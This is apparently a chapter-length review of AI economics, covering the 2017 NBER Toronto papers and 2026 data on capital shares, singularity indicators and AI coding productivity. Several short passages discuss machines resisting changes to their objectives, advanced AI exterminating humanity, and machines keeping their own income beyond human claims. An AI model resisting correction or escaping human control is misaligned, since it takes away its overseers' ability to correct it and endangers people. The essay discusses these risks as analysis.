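His comment is not a record of what he said in Toronto. Political economy was not a topic of the conference, he writes, but it came up in conversations and in his discussion of the paper, and he wanted to take it further in print. The volume appeared in May 2019, twenty months after the meeting. Other responses are even harder to match with what people said there. Tyler Cowen, Manuel Trajtenberg and Betsey Stevenson each discussed a paper on the second day, according to NBER's programme, but Agrawal and colleagues printed separate chapters by them instead of comments.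 The papers that Trajtenberg and Stevenson had discussed, by Joel Mokyr and David Autor, are not in the volume at all. Austan Goolsbee, who sat on the policy panel, has a chapter and Lawrence Summers does not. Jason Furman, whose name is not on the programme, contributed *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation in the Past?*

Francois writes that labour will disappear from production once machines are better at every task, but this does not necessarily follow. A director may employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because her own time is scarce. In the 2017 chapter's fully automated economy, people can still work for what a machine earns, and would stop only if that wage fell below what they needed or were willing to accept.

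### Who would own the machines

Francois argues that capitalist economies succeed by rewarding people who have good ideas and put them into practice, so countries that protect property and tax success lightly lead in developing AI. This justification for inequality disappears once machines do all the inventing, including choosing which risks to take. Every new machine will then trace back, through the earlier machines that led to it, to the last machines that people invented. The owners of those last human inventions would have a claim to all the income that followed.

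Francois reasons that taking that income from them could not discourage invention, because people no longer invent anything. Society could nationalise the machines and share the proceeds equally without slowing growth. If it did not, he expects extreme inequality and "human unrest on a massive scale".

His conclusion that redistribution would not slow growth depends on saving as well as on machines that invent. In the earlier example of an economy where machines make all the goods, people save 21 percent of output and the capital stock grows by 2 percent a year at first. If the new owners saved only 15 percent, investment would just cover depreciation and the capital stock would stop growing. Nationalisation would therefore avoid slowing growth only if the state or the citizens invested as much as the old owners did. A government could arrange this, but it would have to resist voters who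 wanted to spend the money.

A tax expected after machines take over invention can also affect investment before then. An investor who expects 10 dollars a year forever from a machine, and discounts future income at 10 percent a year, will pay up to 100 dollars for it. If she expects the state to take the machine after fifteen years, she will pay at most 76. Expecting a tax in 2050 can therefore delay the machines that would make that tax costless. Francois mentions that low taxes encourage today's inventors, but he does not consider how they would respond if they expected the later tax.

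Francois is less hopeful that redistribution will happen. He expects the owners to think they earned their wealth and, judging from history, to fight to keep it. The first countries to reach this point may find it hard to share the income, because the respect for private property that put them ahead would make them reluctant to tax it. An elite that controlled politics could keep the income for a long time. He gives the example of the Soviet Union, whose rulers stayed in power for decades after losing the cooperation of the population, even without intelligent robots.

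The Soviet example probably understates the danger. Soviet rulers still needed people to work in factories and serve in the army, so they could not ignore them completely. Owners of machines that did all the work would not need the population even for that. But they could afford to be generous. If output were a hundred times higher, 1 percent of it would match the entire income of the old economy. Francois does not explain why an elite would refuse to give up so small a share, although it might do so to keep power.

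Income inequality would also depend on who owned capital beforehand. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell describes Thomas Piketty's argument that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell adds that concentrated ownership makes incomes unequal only if what is owned generates a large share of all income. In Francois's limiting case, machines generate nearly all income, so even a modest gap in ownership would greatly affect inequality.

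### The work of changing the machines' objectives

Francois expects that most people who work will be employed managing the machines. He rejects what he calls the obvious answer, that people will have nothing left to do.

People can easily oversee a machine with a narrow task, such as reading scans for signs of cancer, because its objective is clear and they can check its results. But machines that produce and invent everything would keep redesigning themselves to pursue objectives that people had set long before. Francois doubts that anyone would fully understand the machines after many rounds of redesign.

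Suppose that in 2035 people program the machines to maximise human welfare in a utilitarian way, giving no weight to animals except where they are useful to people. By 2050 people may want to protect other mammals as much as themselves, because they have learned more about animal brains or because their values changed as they got richer. They might even come to value the machines for their own sake. The machines would still be following the 2035 objective. Someone would have to find out what the machines had been doing, explain it to citizens with little technical training, establish what the citizens now want and change the machines accordingly. This checking would be necessary even if it turned out that nothing needed changing.

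The example shows why a fixed objective is dangerous. But people could also instruct the machines in 2035 to follow whatever citizens decide later, and to explain themselves in plain language when asked. Machines could then do most of the checking and explaining. Francois anticipates this and argues that people would have to guide these machines too, because the standards they apply are what is under discussion. He is right that citizens would still have to make up their minds, but this need not take up most of their working time, since citizens of a democracy already choose between governments while holding other jobs.

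He also uses Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no well-defined social objective exists. Arrow proved that no rule can always combine people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few modest requirements, including that no single person dictates the result. The simplest illustration has three citizens and three goals for the machines.

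| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | Consumption | Animal welfare | Space exploration |
| Citizen 2 | Animal welfare | Space exploration | Consumption |
| Citizen 3 | Space exploration | Consumption | Animal welfare |

Two of the three prefer consumption to animal welfare, two prefer animal welfare to space exploration, and two prefer space exploration to consumption. Each option loses a majority vote to another, so there is no majority objective to program.

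The theorem supports Francois's claim that engineers cannot simply look up what society wants. It doesn't show that people would handle the problem better than machines, because a parliament faces the same circle. It is also about combining preferences at one moment, whereas the 2050 example is about preferences that change. And it covers only rankings, so it would not apply if one could measure and add up everyone's well-being, as the utilitarians of 2035 hope to do. The strongest reason to keep people involved is that citizens want a say in the decision, whether or not they would decide well.

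This political work would also matter for the growth theory, although Francois does not make the connection. If every major redesign of the machines had to wait for a public decision, people would again be a bottleneck, and growth could not go much faster than political decisions allowed. If redesign continued between decisions, the decisions might come too late, since an economy growing by 30 percent a year would be about fifty times as large in 2050 as in 2035.

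The work would also do little to spread income, because Francois expects most such work to arise in what he calls inclusive societies, where all citizens already share the income from the machines and have a voice. If a small elite owned the machines, few people would have any say in the machines' objectives, and there would be little need to consult or inform everyone else.

All of this depends on his assumption that people will find fail-safes to stop machines that work against human welfare. He cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and says he is "explicitly excluding that particular dystopia". This is a legitimate way to isolate the political question, but his own description of the machines makes the assumption demanding. The fail-safes would have to work on machines that no human fully understands, and the machines would have to let people change the machines' objectives.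 If they resisted, people in 2050 could agree completely about animal welfare and still be unable to help the animals.

### A singularity with steady growth

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz presented their paper that afternoon. Their chapter, in the manuscript of December 2017, is the other contribution known to give a singularity a formal role. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume that machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

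Y = F(K, H + M)

H is human labour, M is machine labour and K is conventional capital. Doubling all the inputs doubles output.

Adding a machine raises output by exactly what the machine earns, leaving nothing for anyone else. The machine also makes labour more abundant relative to conventional capital, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. For a small addition, workers' total loss exactly equals capital owners' total gain. The table's example assumes that labour initially earns two thirds of output and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one.

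| | Output | Workers' income | Income of conventional capital | Income of machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labour | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| As much machine labour as human labour | 159 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Conventional capital then doubles | 200 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Total labour and capital at ten times their original levels | 1,000 | 67 | 333 | 600 |

In the second row, workers have lost 14 and the owners of conventional capital have gained 20. Once investment has caught up, wages return to their old level. The economy can then add machines and capital in proportion, and labour no longer limits output. In the last row, those same wages are only 7 percent of the total.

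Korinek and Stiglitz use the term "singularity point" for the moment when it becomes cost-effective for machines to start fully replacing workers. They compare it to what Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind and note that Aghion and colleagues make a similar point. But their singularity is much milder. The economy grows exponentially just by accumulating machines and capital, as in the 2017 chapter's case of full automation without better technology. Its growth rate need not rise, so this is neither a Type I nor a Type II growth explosion.

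Korinek and Stiglitz showed this result in Toronto under the heading "Panglossian world: singularity", in their slides *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017). The label fits because the wage result is fragile. Investors choose machine labour or conventional capital, whichever earns more, until both earn the same. If machine labour becomes cheaper to build, they build more of it relative to conventional capital, and the wage falls. With the production function in the table, and if both kinds of capital wear out at the same rate, halving the relative cost of machine labour lowers the wage by 21 percent, and a tenfold fall lowers it by 54 percent.

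In slides for a Washington conference a few months later, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) described the less comfortable case. If machines can replace workers, the wage depends on the cost of using a machine, which could be less than a person needs to live on. For example, if a machine that does one worker's job costs $50,000, using it costs $10,000 a year, with interest at 5 percent and wear at 15 percent. If its price falls to $5,000, the worker has to compete with a machine that costs $1,000 a year to use.

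### When taxes can compensate workers

The chapter's harder case is an economy that can't manufacture everything it needs. Land and energy eventually limit growth, real wages fall, and the owners of these resources collect the gains. Suppose capital initially earns 30 percent of output, labour 60 percent and land 10 percent, again with an elasticity of one.

| Capital and total labour, relative to the start | Output | Workers' income | Land rent | Part of the increase in rent needed to compensate workers |
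|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 10 | |
| 10 | 794 | 48 | 79 | 18% |
| 100 | 6,310 | 38 | 631 | 4% |

Workers lose more and more, but compensating them gets easier because rents rise much faster than wages fall. A tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land, so Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the state could make everyone better off without discouraging production. They make a similar case for taxing windfall gains on capital built before the machines arrived, though this tax is harder to apply because the tax office has to tell old capital from new.

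This is a firmer basis for redistribution than the one Francois offers, because a tax on land is harmless while people still invent, even if investors see it coming. His tax becomes harmless only when people no longer invent. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that high taxes on extreme success would deter much invention. They see little reason to think Bill Gates would have worked or invested much less had he known in advance that the state would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is an opinion about one man, and they offer no estimate of the effect.

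Korinek and Stiglitz also defend redistribution through taxes and transfers as a substitute for insurance. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now be paying the losers under a contract. Such insurance never existed, partly because nobody can write a contract about an invention nobody has imagined yet. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't justify complete compensation, because innovators who had insured away all their gains would have little reason to innovate.

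Compensation can fail if redistribution wastes so much output that workers remain worse off, giving them good reason to oppose the machines. In an economy with serious market failures, a new technology can even leave everyone worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this may have happened in the Great Depression, when better farming methods lowered farm prices, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and urban factories lost their rural customers. In their September 2017 slides, they called it "almost surely" true that redistribution was cheap enough for everyone to gain. In December they wrote that this was likely but they could not entirely rule out the opposite.

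If the state can't redistribute directly, they suggest changing the rules under which innovators earn their profits. A shorter patent brings prices down sooner but weakens the incentive to invent. Alternatively, the state can let patents run longer and tax capital to benefit workers. They show that the state can then protect workers while keeping some patent protection, provided that investors don't cut the supply of capital too much in response to the tax.

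Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates how far labour's share of output could fall from 60 percent before workers as a group had less than they would have had without AI. The faster the growth, the further the share could fall. If AI raised growth to 5 percent a year, it could fall to about 45 percent over ten years, and with growth of 10 percent, to 28 percent. The calculation implies growth of about 2 percent without AI, and on that basis the 28 percent would drop to 13 percent after twenty years. These are totals for all workers, so many individuals could still lose.

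Korinek and Stiglitz's presentation left out the "separate question" of whether politicians would do any of this. In the chapter, they argue that where workers are a majority, sensible innovators should support redistribution to avoid a backlash, but each contributes little to inequality and would rather leave the cost to others. They add that employers in the industrial revolution also had a reason to support public schooling, because they needed skilled workers, but that this reason disappears once machines are clever enough. This offers an explanation for why elites would resist, as Francois predicted.

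### Superhuman machines and the return of Malthus

The last part of the chapter is about machines more intelligent than people. The Toronto slides do not cover this subject, though Korinek and Stiglitz may have mentioned it aloud. They cite Bostrom for a median expert estimate that AI will reach the human level around 2040 to 2050. They expect it would far exceed that level soon afterwards, much as Good had argued.

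Korinek and Stiglitz consider two possibilities. In the first, people enhance their own intelligence with machines. Human intelligence now varies within a narrow range, but the rich could buy enhancements that make them many times more productive than everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz compare access to enhancement with access to health care, which some countries treat as a right and others ration by ability to pay. If the gap became wide enough, the enhanced would in effect be a separate species.

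In the second, AI systems develop separately and people cannot or do not own them. Korinek and Stiglitz treat people and machines as two populations that compete for resources, as in the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Each population has one technology for producing goods and another for turning goods into more of its own kind. Machines improve at both, while human reproduction, which requires food, housing and many years, hardly changes.

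At first people benefit from cheap goods, and the machines mostly need materials such as silicon that people care little about. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy. If the machines began by using 1 percent as much energy as people and their use doubled every two years, they would overtake people in less than fourteen years. People might not starve, but Korinek and Stiglitz think the population would shrink if many people decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

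They doubt that anyone could stop the development of such machines, since a graduate student in a garage might build the first one. They propose giving people permanent rights to land and energy and barring them from selling these rights to machines. The rights would protect people in the way that owning a home protects a family when rents rise. They call the result a kind of human "reservation".

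The ban on sales needs more justification than Korinek and Stiglitz provide. If a machine pays a very high price for a plot of land, the seller can invest the money and may end up better off. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to outbid people because machines are more patient and earn higher returns. The ban would therefore mainly protect sellers who would spend the money, and their children. They also mention a regular income that rises with the price of resources, which would give people similar protection and leave them free to move.

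Both remedies require machines to respect human property. Korinek and Stiglitz admit this in a footnote, and in another they compare people facing a superintelligence to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. In a third, they mention that an advanced AI might exterminate humanity because people stood in its way, but they set that risk aside by assuming that the social and economic system survives. Francois similarly assumes that fail-safes work. In *Dos Capital*, a critique of later arguments about wealth after full automation, the blogger Zvi lists similar unstated premises, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that their claims hold indefinitely.

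The main difference between the fourth and sixth parts of the chapter is who owns the machines. If people own them, falling wages are a problem of distribution among people, which taxes can solve. If the machines keep their own income, people have no claim on most of the economy's output, and a government would have to tax beings more intelligent than itself.

### Cowen on living without work

Cowen (2017) noted on his blog that his role in Toronto was to comment on Korinek and Stiglitz, who in their chapter thank him for his comments. His printed contribution, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowen 2019), doesn't mention them. It lists topics he thought other economists had overlooked, several of which bear on Korinek and Stiglitz's conclusions.

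Cowen considers full automation as a thought experiment. Robots could make more robots, and software might invent new products and organise their production. Labour would no longer be scarce. Energy, and possibly land, would then limit output, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, and the returns to education might be very low. Cowen adds that good government might be the scarce input, a possibility Korinek and Stiglitz leave out. Places with secure property rights, such as Singapore, would then benefit most. He does not discuss whether growth would accelerate or how soon any of this might happen.

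Cowen is more optimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz about prices. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so AI could make many goods very cheap, and even people who lost their jobs would gain as consumers. Mobile phones have helped Africans in this way, although hardly any of the jobs making them were ever in Africa. The gains would be smaller if AI needed expensive hardware. Cowen suggests that people could live on a little wealth if prices were low enough, and that the state might give everyone some land or shares in a national fund. In the land example above, workers who owned 18 percent of the land from the start would lose nothing when capital and labour increased tenfold.

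His most serious objection to taxing the winners is that they may live in a different country from the losers. If factories need hardly any workers, low wages are no longer a reason to build them in poor countries, and Africa may never be able to industrialise as Japan and South Korea did. Voters who support transfers to their fellow citizens seldom want to send much money to distant countries, so Korinek and Stiglitz's tax on windfall gains could work well in the United States without helping people in Africa.

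Cowen then looks for countries where citizens already do little work, and names Brunei and Qatar. Both are monarchies that depend on oil and gas, give their citizens a lot of money and leave much of the work to foreigners. He considers this not so different from relying on robots. Neither country seems to him to be moving towards democracy. Rulers who control the income can buy off opponents in advance, and the middle class is too weak to stop them. In the chapter he calls redistribution a "politically tricky concept". Cowen (2018) warns more bluntly in the abstract that corruption may make large-scale redistribution impractical.

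Two small monarchies are weak evidence, and neither was a democracy before it became rich. Cowen responds to the counterexample of Norway by noting that without oil it would still be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark. Brunei and Qatar would be much poorer. By this test, a rich democracy that automated everything would at first resemble Norway, because without its new machines it would still be as rich as it is today. It would become more like Qatar as the machines' output far exceeded what people could produce themselves, or as people lost the skills to produce things without them. The comparison therefore gives democracies a reason to decide early who owns the machines, while citizens still have bargaining power.

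Cowen thinks governments may have to redistribute status as well as money, perhaps by giving people jobs, but everyone may see that the jobs are pointless. Korinek and Stiglitz would prefer subsidised jobs to cash if people find meaning in work, though they point out that many retired people live meaningful lives without it. Francois's political work would not seem pointless if it really was necessary.

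### Kahneman's remarks in the room

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, discussed a paper by Colin Camerer on behavioural economics on the second morning, two hours before the growth session. Of these responses, his is closest to what participants heard. *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman 2019) is labelled as a slightly edited version of his spoken remarks, and a rough transcript by Joshua Gans, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* reposted within days of the conference, confirms this. At the conference he said that AI had taken eight months to beat people at the board game Go, when the forecast had been ten years. The printed version makes the same argument but says it took less time "by an order of magnitude".

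Kahneman noticed that speakers kept asking whether anything would remain reserved for people. "Frankly, I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do," he replied. He described the brain as a computer made of meat, with no magic in it. He added that deep learning had taken off only eight years earlier and that progress was already faster than people had expected.

Kahneman also disputed the common claim that judgement and emotional contact will always be human work. People's judgement is inconsistent, and they often give different answers when they face the same question twice. A simple equation derived from a clinician's past predictions predicts outcomes better than the clinician does, because it applies the same reasoning without the random errors. Yann LeCun had said the day before that people would always want emotional contact from other people. Kahneman thought this was probably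 wrong. He could imagine many old people preferring a friendly robot, always pleasant, to being looked after by their own children.

Care for the elderly is a standard example of work that causes the Baumol effect, so this disagreement concerns the central argument of the 2017 chapter. If LeCun was right, a human bottleneck would remain however capable machines became, because customers would insist on a person, whereas Kahneman's view implied that it would last only until the robots were good enough. Neither had evidence about which people would choose once they could buy either.

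Kahneman's view of judgement also conflicts with Francois's belief that people will be irreplaceable in setting objectives. Kahneman argued that a program that had observed someone's choices could make better choices for that person because it would be free of noise. The clinical evidence supports this where there is a later outcome to check, such as whether a patient recovered, but no such outcome shows whether society was right to start caring more about animals. A program that learned from people's choices in 2035 would also reproduce their values at that time, and filtering out noise might remove the first signs that they were changing their minds.

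His remarks were about what machines could eventually do. He argued that the brain contains no magic, but that doesn't establish how much replacing the brain would cost, and he made no prediction about economic growth. Still, his remarks have held up better than most others made in Toronto. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Ajay Agrawal opened another NBER conference in September 2025 by reading from them. They call his comments remarkably prescient, and describe the 2019 volume that included them as mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems good at specific tasks.

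## Measurements: from capital shares to AI-written code

Kahneman and the other speakers in Toronto were guessing what machines would eventually do. Economists' data in 2017 covered older machines, mostly industrial robots and computers, and showed only indirectly how much work these had taken over. By 2026, researchers could track both the code that AI wrote for individual programmers and the software those programmers released.

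### Capital shares and robots

The share of American income going to capital had been rising since about 2000. Aghion and colleagues found the same rise within many industries, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, telecommunications and retail, so a shift of the economy towards industries that use a lot of capital can't fully explain it. The main exceptions were services such as education, health and government. Their capital share had fallen substantially between 1950 and 1980, for reasons the authors did not know, and had changed little since 1990.

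Several things other than automation could have caused the rise in capital's share of income. Income may have shifted within each industry to "superstar" firms with high capital shares. Weaker competition may have let firms raise prices further above their costs, and the national accounts count the additional profit as capital income. Changes in union membership may also have contributed. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists would need a much more careful analysis before drawing any conclusions.

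If robots were responsible for the rising capital share, the effect should be clearest in carmaking, which installed more than 56 percent of new industrial robots in 2014. No other industry installed as many as 12 percent. In the manufacture of transport equipment, the capital share had risen in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but had fallen in Italy and the United Kingdom since 1995. In 2014 it was over 50 percent in the United States and only about 20 percent in the United Kingdom. Some of this gap may come from definitions, because the European figures include aircraft and ships while, according to the chart's note, the American source covers motor vehicles. But carmakers in both countries could buy the same robots, so automation probably explains little of the gap.

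Aghion and colleagues then plotted each industry's change in capital share between 2004 and 2014 against its change in robots relative to value added, and found little correlation. A more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, using data from 1993 to 2007, also found no systematic relationship between robots and income shares, though labour productivity tended to grow faster in industries that adopted robots. Robots were still a small part of the economy, and a plot of ten years of data, with one industry far ahead of the rest, can't separate the effect of robots from other influences on the capital share.

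The missing correlation counts against Zeira's model, in which the capital share equals the automated share of tasks. It is much weaker evidence against the 2017 model, where automation and the accumulation of machines push the share in opposite directions. But because the 2017 model is compatible with a rising, falling or constant capital share, data on capital shares can't support it either.

David Autor and Anna Salomons tested the Baumol effect more directly in another paper at the conference. According to the abstract in NBER's summary, they used data on 19 countries over more than 35 years and found that employment in an industry falls as its productivity rises. Total employment still grew, because higher productivity raised incomes and people spent more in other industries. Many of the new jobs were in services that employ highly skilled workers.

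### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether ordinary statistics would show a singularity approaching. To find out what to look for, he simulated an economy with a constant number of workers and a single kind of capital, "information capital", whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year. He set the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent a year, his definition of a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to fit on his chart. Wages rise faster and faster, but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

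He first examined American consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending, which is the Baumol effect. The effect was very small, reducing annual consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Information technology's share of spending, however, rose while its prices fell.

Six further tests concern production. Two of them involve total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital.

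| Test | What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found in the 2017 version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | It is above one | Close to one, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | It accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital share of income | It rises towards 100% | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
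| Capital relative to output | It rises ever faster | It fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | It rose slowly | Positive |
| Unmeasured productivity growth | Industries that use information technology become much more productive | No broad improvement | Negative |

Nordhaus used the last test to address the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If statisticians overlook an improvement in software, and a haulage firm uses this software to deliver more goods with the same lorries and drivers, the gain appears as productivity growth in haulage. Nordhaus found no such pattern across the industries that use information technology. He accepted that the statistics underestimate some products, such as mobile phones.

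Both positive results imply that the singularity is far away. If the capital share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. Software made up only 1.6 percent of American private fixed assets in 2012, and computers 0.5 percent, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data.

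The test of capital relative to output is less informative than it looks, because a slowly falling ratio is compatible with full automation. Nordhaus counts capital in units of what it can do, so a machine that becomes twice as good counts as two. In his equations, output becomes proportional to capital measured this way as labour loses its importance, so the ratio levels off. Without this quality adjustment, the ratio falls. In the chapter's fully automated economy, capital falls from three years of output to one and a half when technology doubles.

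Slow productivity growth is strong evidence that no singularity was under way in 2014, but weak evidence about one several decades away. In the earlier example of an economy a century from infinite output, growth rises only from 2 to 2.7 percent in the first 25 years. American productivity growth has varied by more than this between decades without any singularity. The two projected dates also assume that past trends continue at the same speed, but under the singularity hypothesis they would not.

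One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technology. The participant accepted that the tests are evidence against a singularity soon, but added that a singularity even a hundred years away would be among the most important facts about the future.

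Nordhaus did not think history settled the matter either. He observed that removing one of two pilots from an aeroplane doubles the output per pilot, and removing the last one makes it infinite. Past data contain many examples of the first step and few of the second. The version of his paper published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021 has the same six tests, and Nordhaus still concluded that the singularity was not near.

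### Harder ideas and slow productivity growth

One possible reason for slow productivity growth is that research has become less productive. In September 2017, the month of the conference, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb circulated *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which they published in 2020. They measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers, and research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort.

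The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years. But keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, halving every 13 years.

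These figures cover the whole research process, from the money spent to the resulting growth, and Jones's estimate of −2 for φ rests on this kind of evidence. Economic growth also depends on ideas from abroad and other things besides domestic research, so the aggregate figure is less certain than the one for chips. The data do not show whether machines could supply research effort as well as people did.

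Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested in Toronto that deep learning might become a new "method of invention" and so change how people do research. They found that papers and patents in AI had shifted strongly towards learning systems since 2009. The shift shows what researchers were working on, but not whether they were discovering more.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four explanations for why productivity growth had halved while AI improved. Hopes for the technology might be false, the statistics might miss its benefits, a few firms might be capturing the gains at the expense of others, or the gains might take time to appear. They thought the delay was the main reason. The most impressive systems had not yet spread widely, and firms needed new skills, new ways of working and further inventions to make use of them.

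Such preparations can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around a new system. Statisticians count the 90 units but not the reorganisation, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent when the firm is investing most. The stock market may value the investment before it appears in any output figure. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warned that some statistics might have the wrong sign.

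Their explanation is plausible because earlier technologies followed the same pattern. But until someone specifies how long the delay should last, people can use it to explain any lack of results.

### The national figures in 2026

Nine years later, Brynjolfsson directs a research group that updates Nordhaus's tests every month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve American indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and drops the one on capital relative to output, because the ratio could move in either direction. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how the series might have moved if it had stayed level after 2010. They count the latest one-year average as mild evidence of a transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is at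 or above the 95th.

| Indicator, as of 1 July 2026 | Evidence of a transformation |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
| Real interest rate over ten years | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Capital share along the whole supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital share along the whole supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
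| Information-processing equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of nonresidential fixed assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The Stanford researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation, and the two strong results, for the capital share and the share of software and research, do not contradict them. The simulations hold each series level after 2010, so a series that keeps rising as it did before scores highly. Both of these series are continuing old upward trends. The rise in the capital share began around 2000, so AI as it exists today cannot have started it.

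Investment in AI is visible mainly in the equipment figures. Information-processing equipment's share of the equipment stock has returned to its level of the early 2000s. The stock includes machines bought many years ago, so even a large increase in spending on data centres takes time to change this share. Software is also growing relative to other research capital. None of the three growth measures shows a break from the past.

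One would expect this combination if firms were investing now and the benefits came later, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors predicted in 2017, but also if the investment turned out to be a mistake. Interest rates can't be used to tell which is happening. They rise when people expect to be much richer soon and so have less reason to save, but they also rise when governments borrow heavily.

The supply-chain indicators come closest to measuring the 2017 chapter's condition for an explosion. When someone buys a computer, part of the price goes to the manufacturer's workers and owners and the rest to suppliers, who pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. The indicator is the total share of the price that goes to capital owners along this chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without any paid labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, so the industry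 that makes AI hardware is not moving towards that point.

### From lines of code to releases

National statistics can't show why a large gain in one kind of work has so little effect on the total. Software development is a good place to study this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. They save changes to a program in batches called "commits". When a set of changes is ready, they open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the shared program. From time to time, the team packages the program as a "release" that others can install.

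Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their projects. The study, dated May 2026, combines public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. It covers three generations of tools. The first completes code as the programmer types, the second works on a program alongside the programmer, and the third completes assignments alone.

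Developers who adopt such tools may differ from those who do not, and by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI. After adopting all three generations of tools, developers did more at every stage, but the gains were smaller at later stages.

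| Stage | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first row measures a single task, the middle rows measure intermediate stages, and only the last measures something close to a finished product. Even with the simplest tool, automatic completion, the gains shrink closer to the finished product: lines of code rose by 228 percent, commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people still have to do in reviewing the code and preparing the release, in line with the weak-link argument. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next.

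This is a very low value. Suppose AI-written code and later human effort have equal weight and start in equal amounts. If the human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Firms can raise this ceiling by reorganising. If half of the staff had been writing code and all of them moved to the later stages, the ceiling would rise from 1.26 to about 2.5 times the original output. An estimate from the first years of a technology may therefore understate what firms can achieve after reorganising.

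Some of the decline may also come from how output is measured. AI can produce long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may not contain 17 times as much useful work. The drop from lines to commits is therefore poor evidence of a human bottleneck. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is better evidence, although it would overstate the loss if each release now contained more improvements. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data largely omit companies' internal software.

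They also looked at whether people use the additional software. Since mid-2025, developers have added many more new apps to Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat more to Google Play, and hardly any more to SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them; the data don't show which. Coding tools also can't increase the number of hours people have for using apps.

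### A company that set out to double its output

A firm's own records show more of what happens between writing code and finishing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the company took no part in the analysis.

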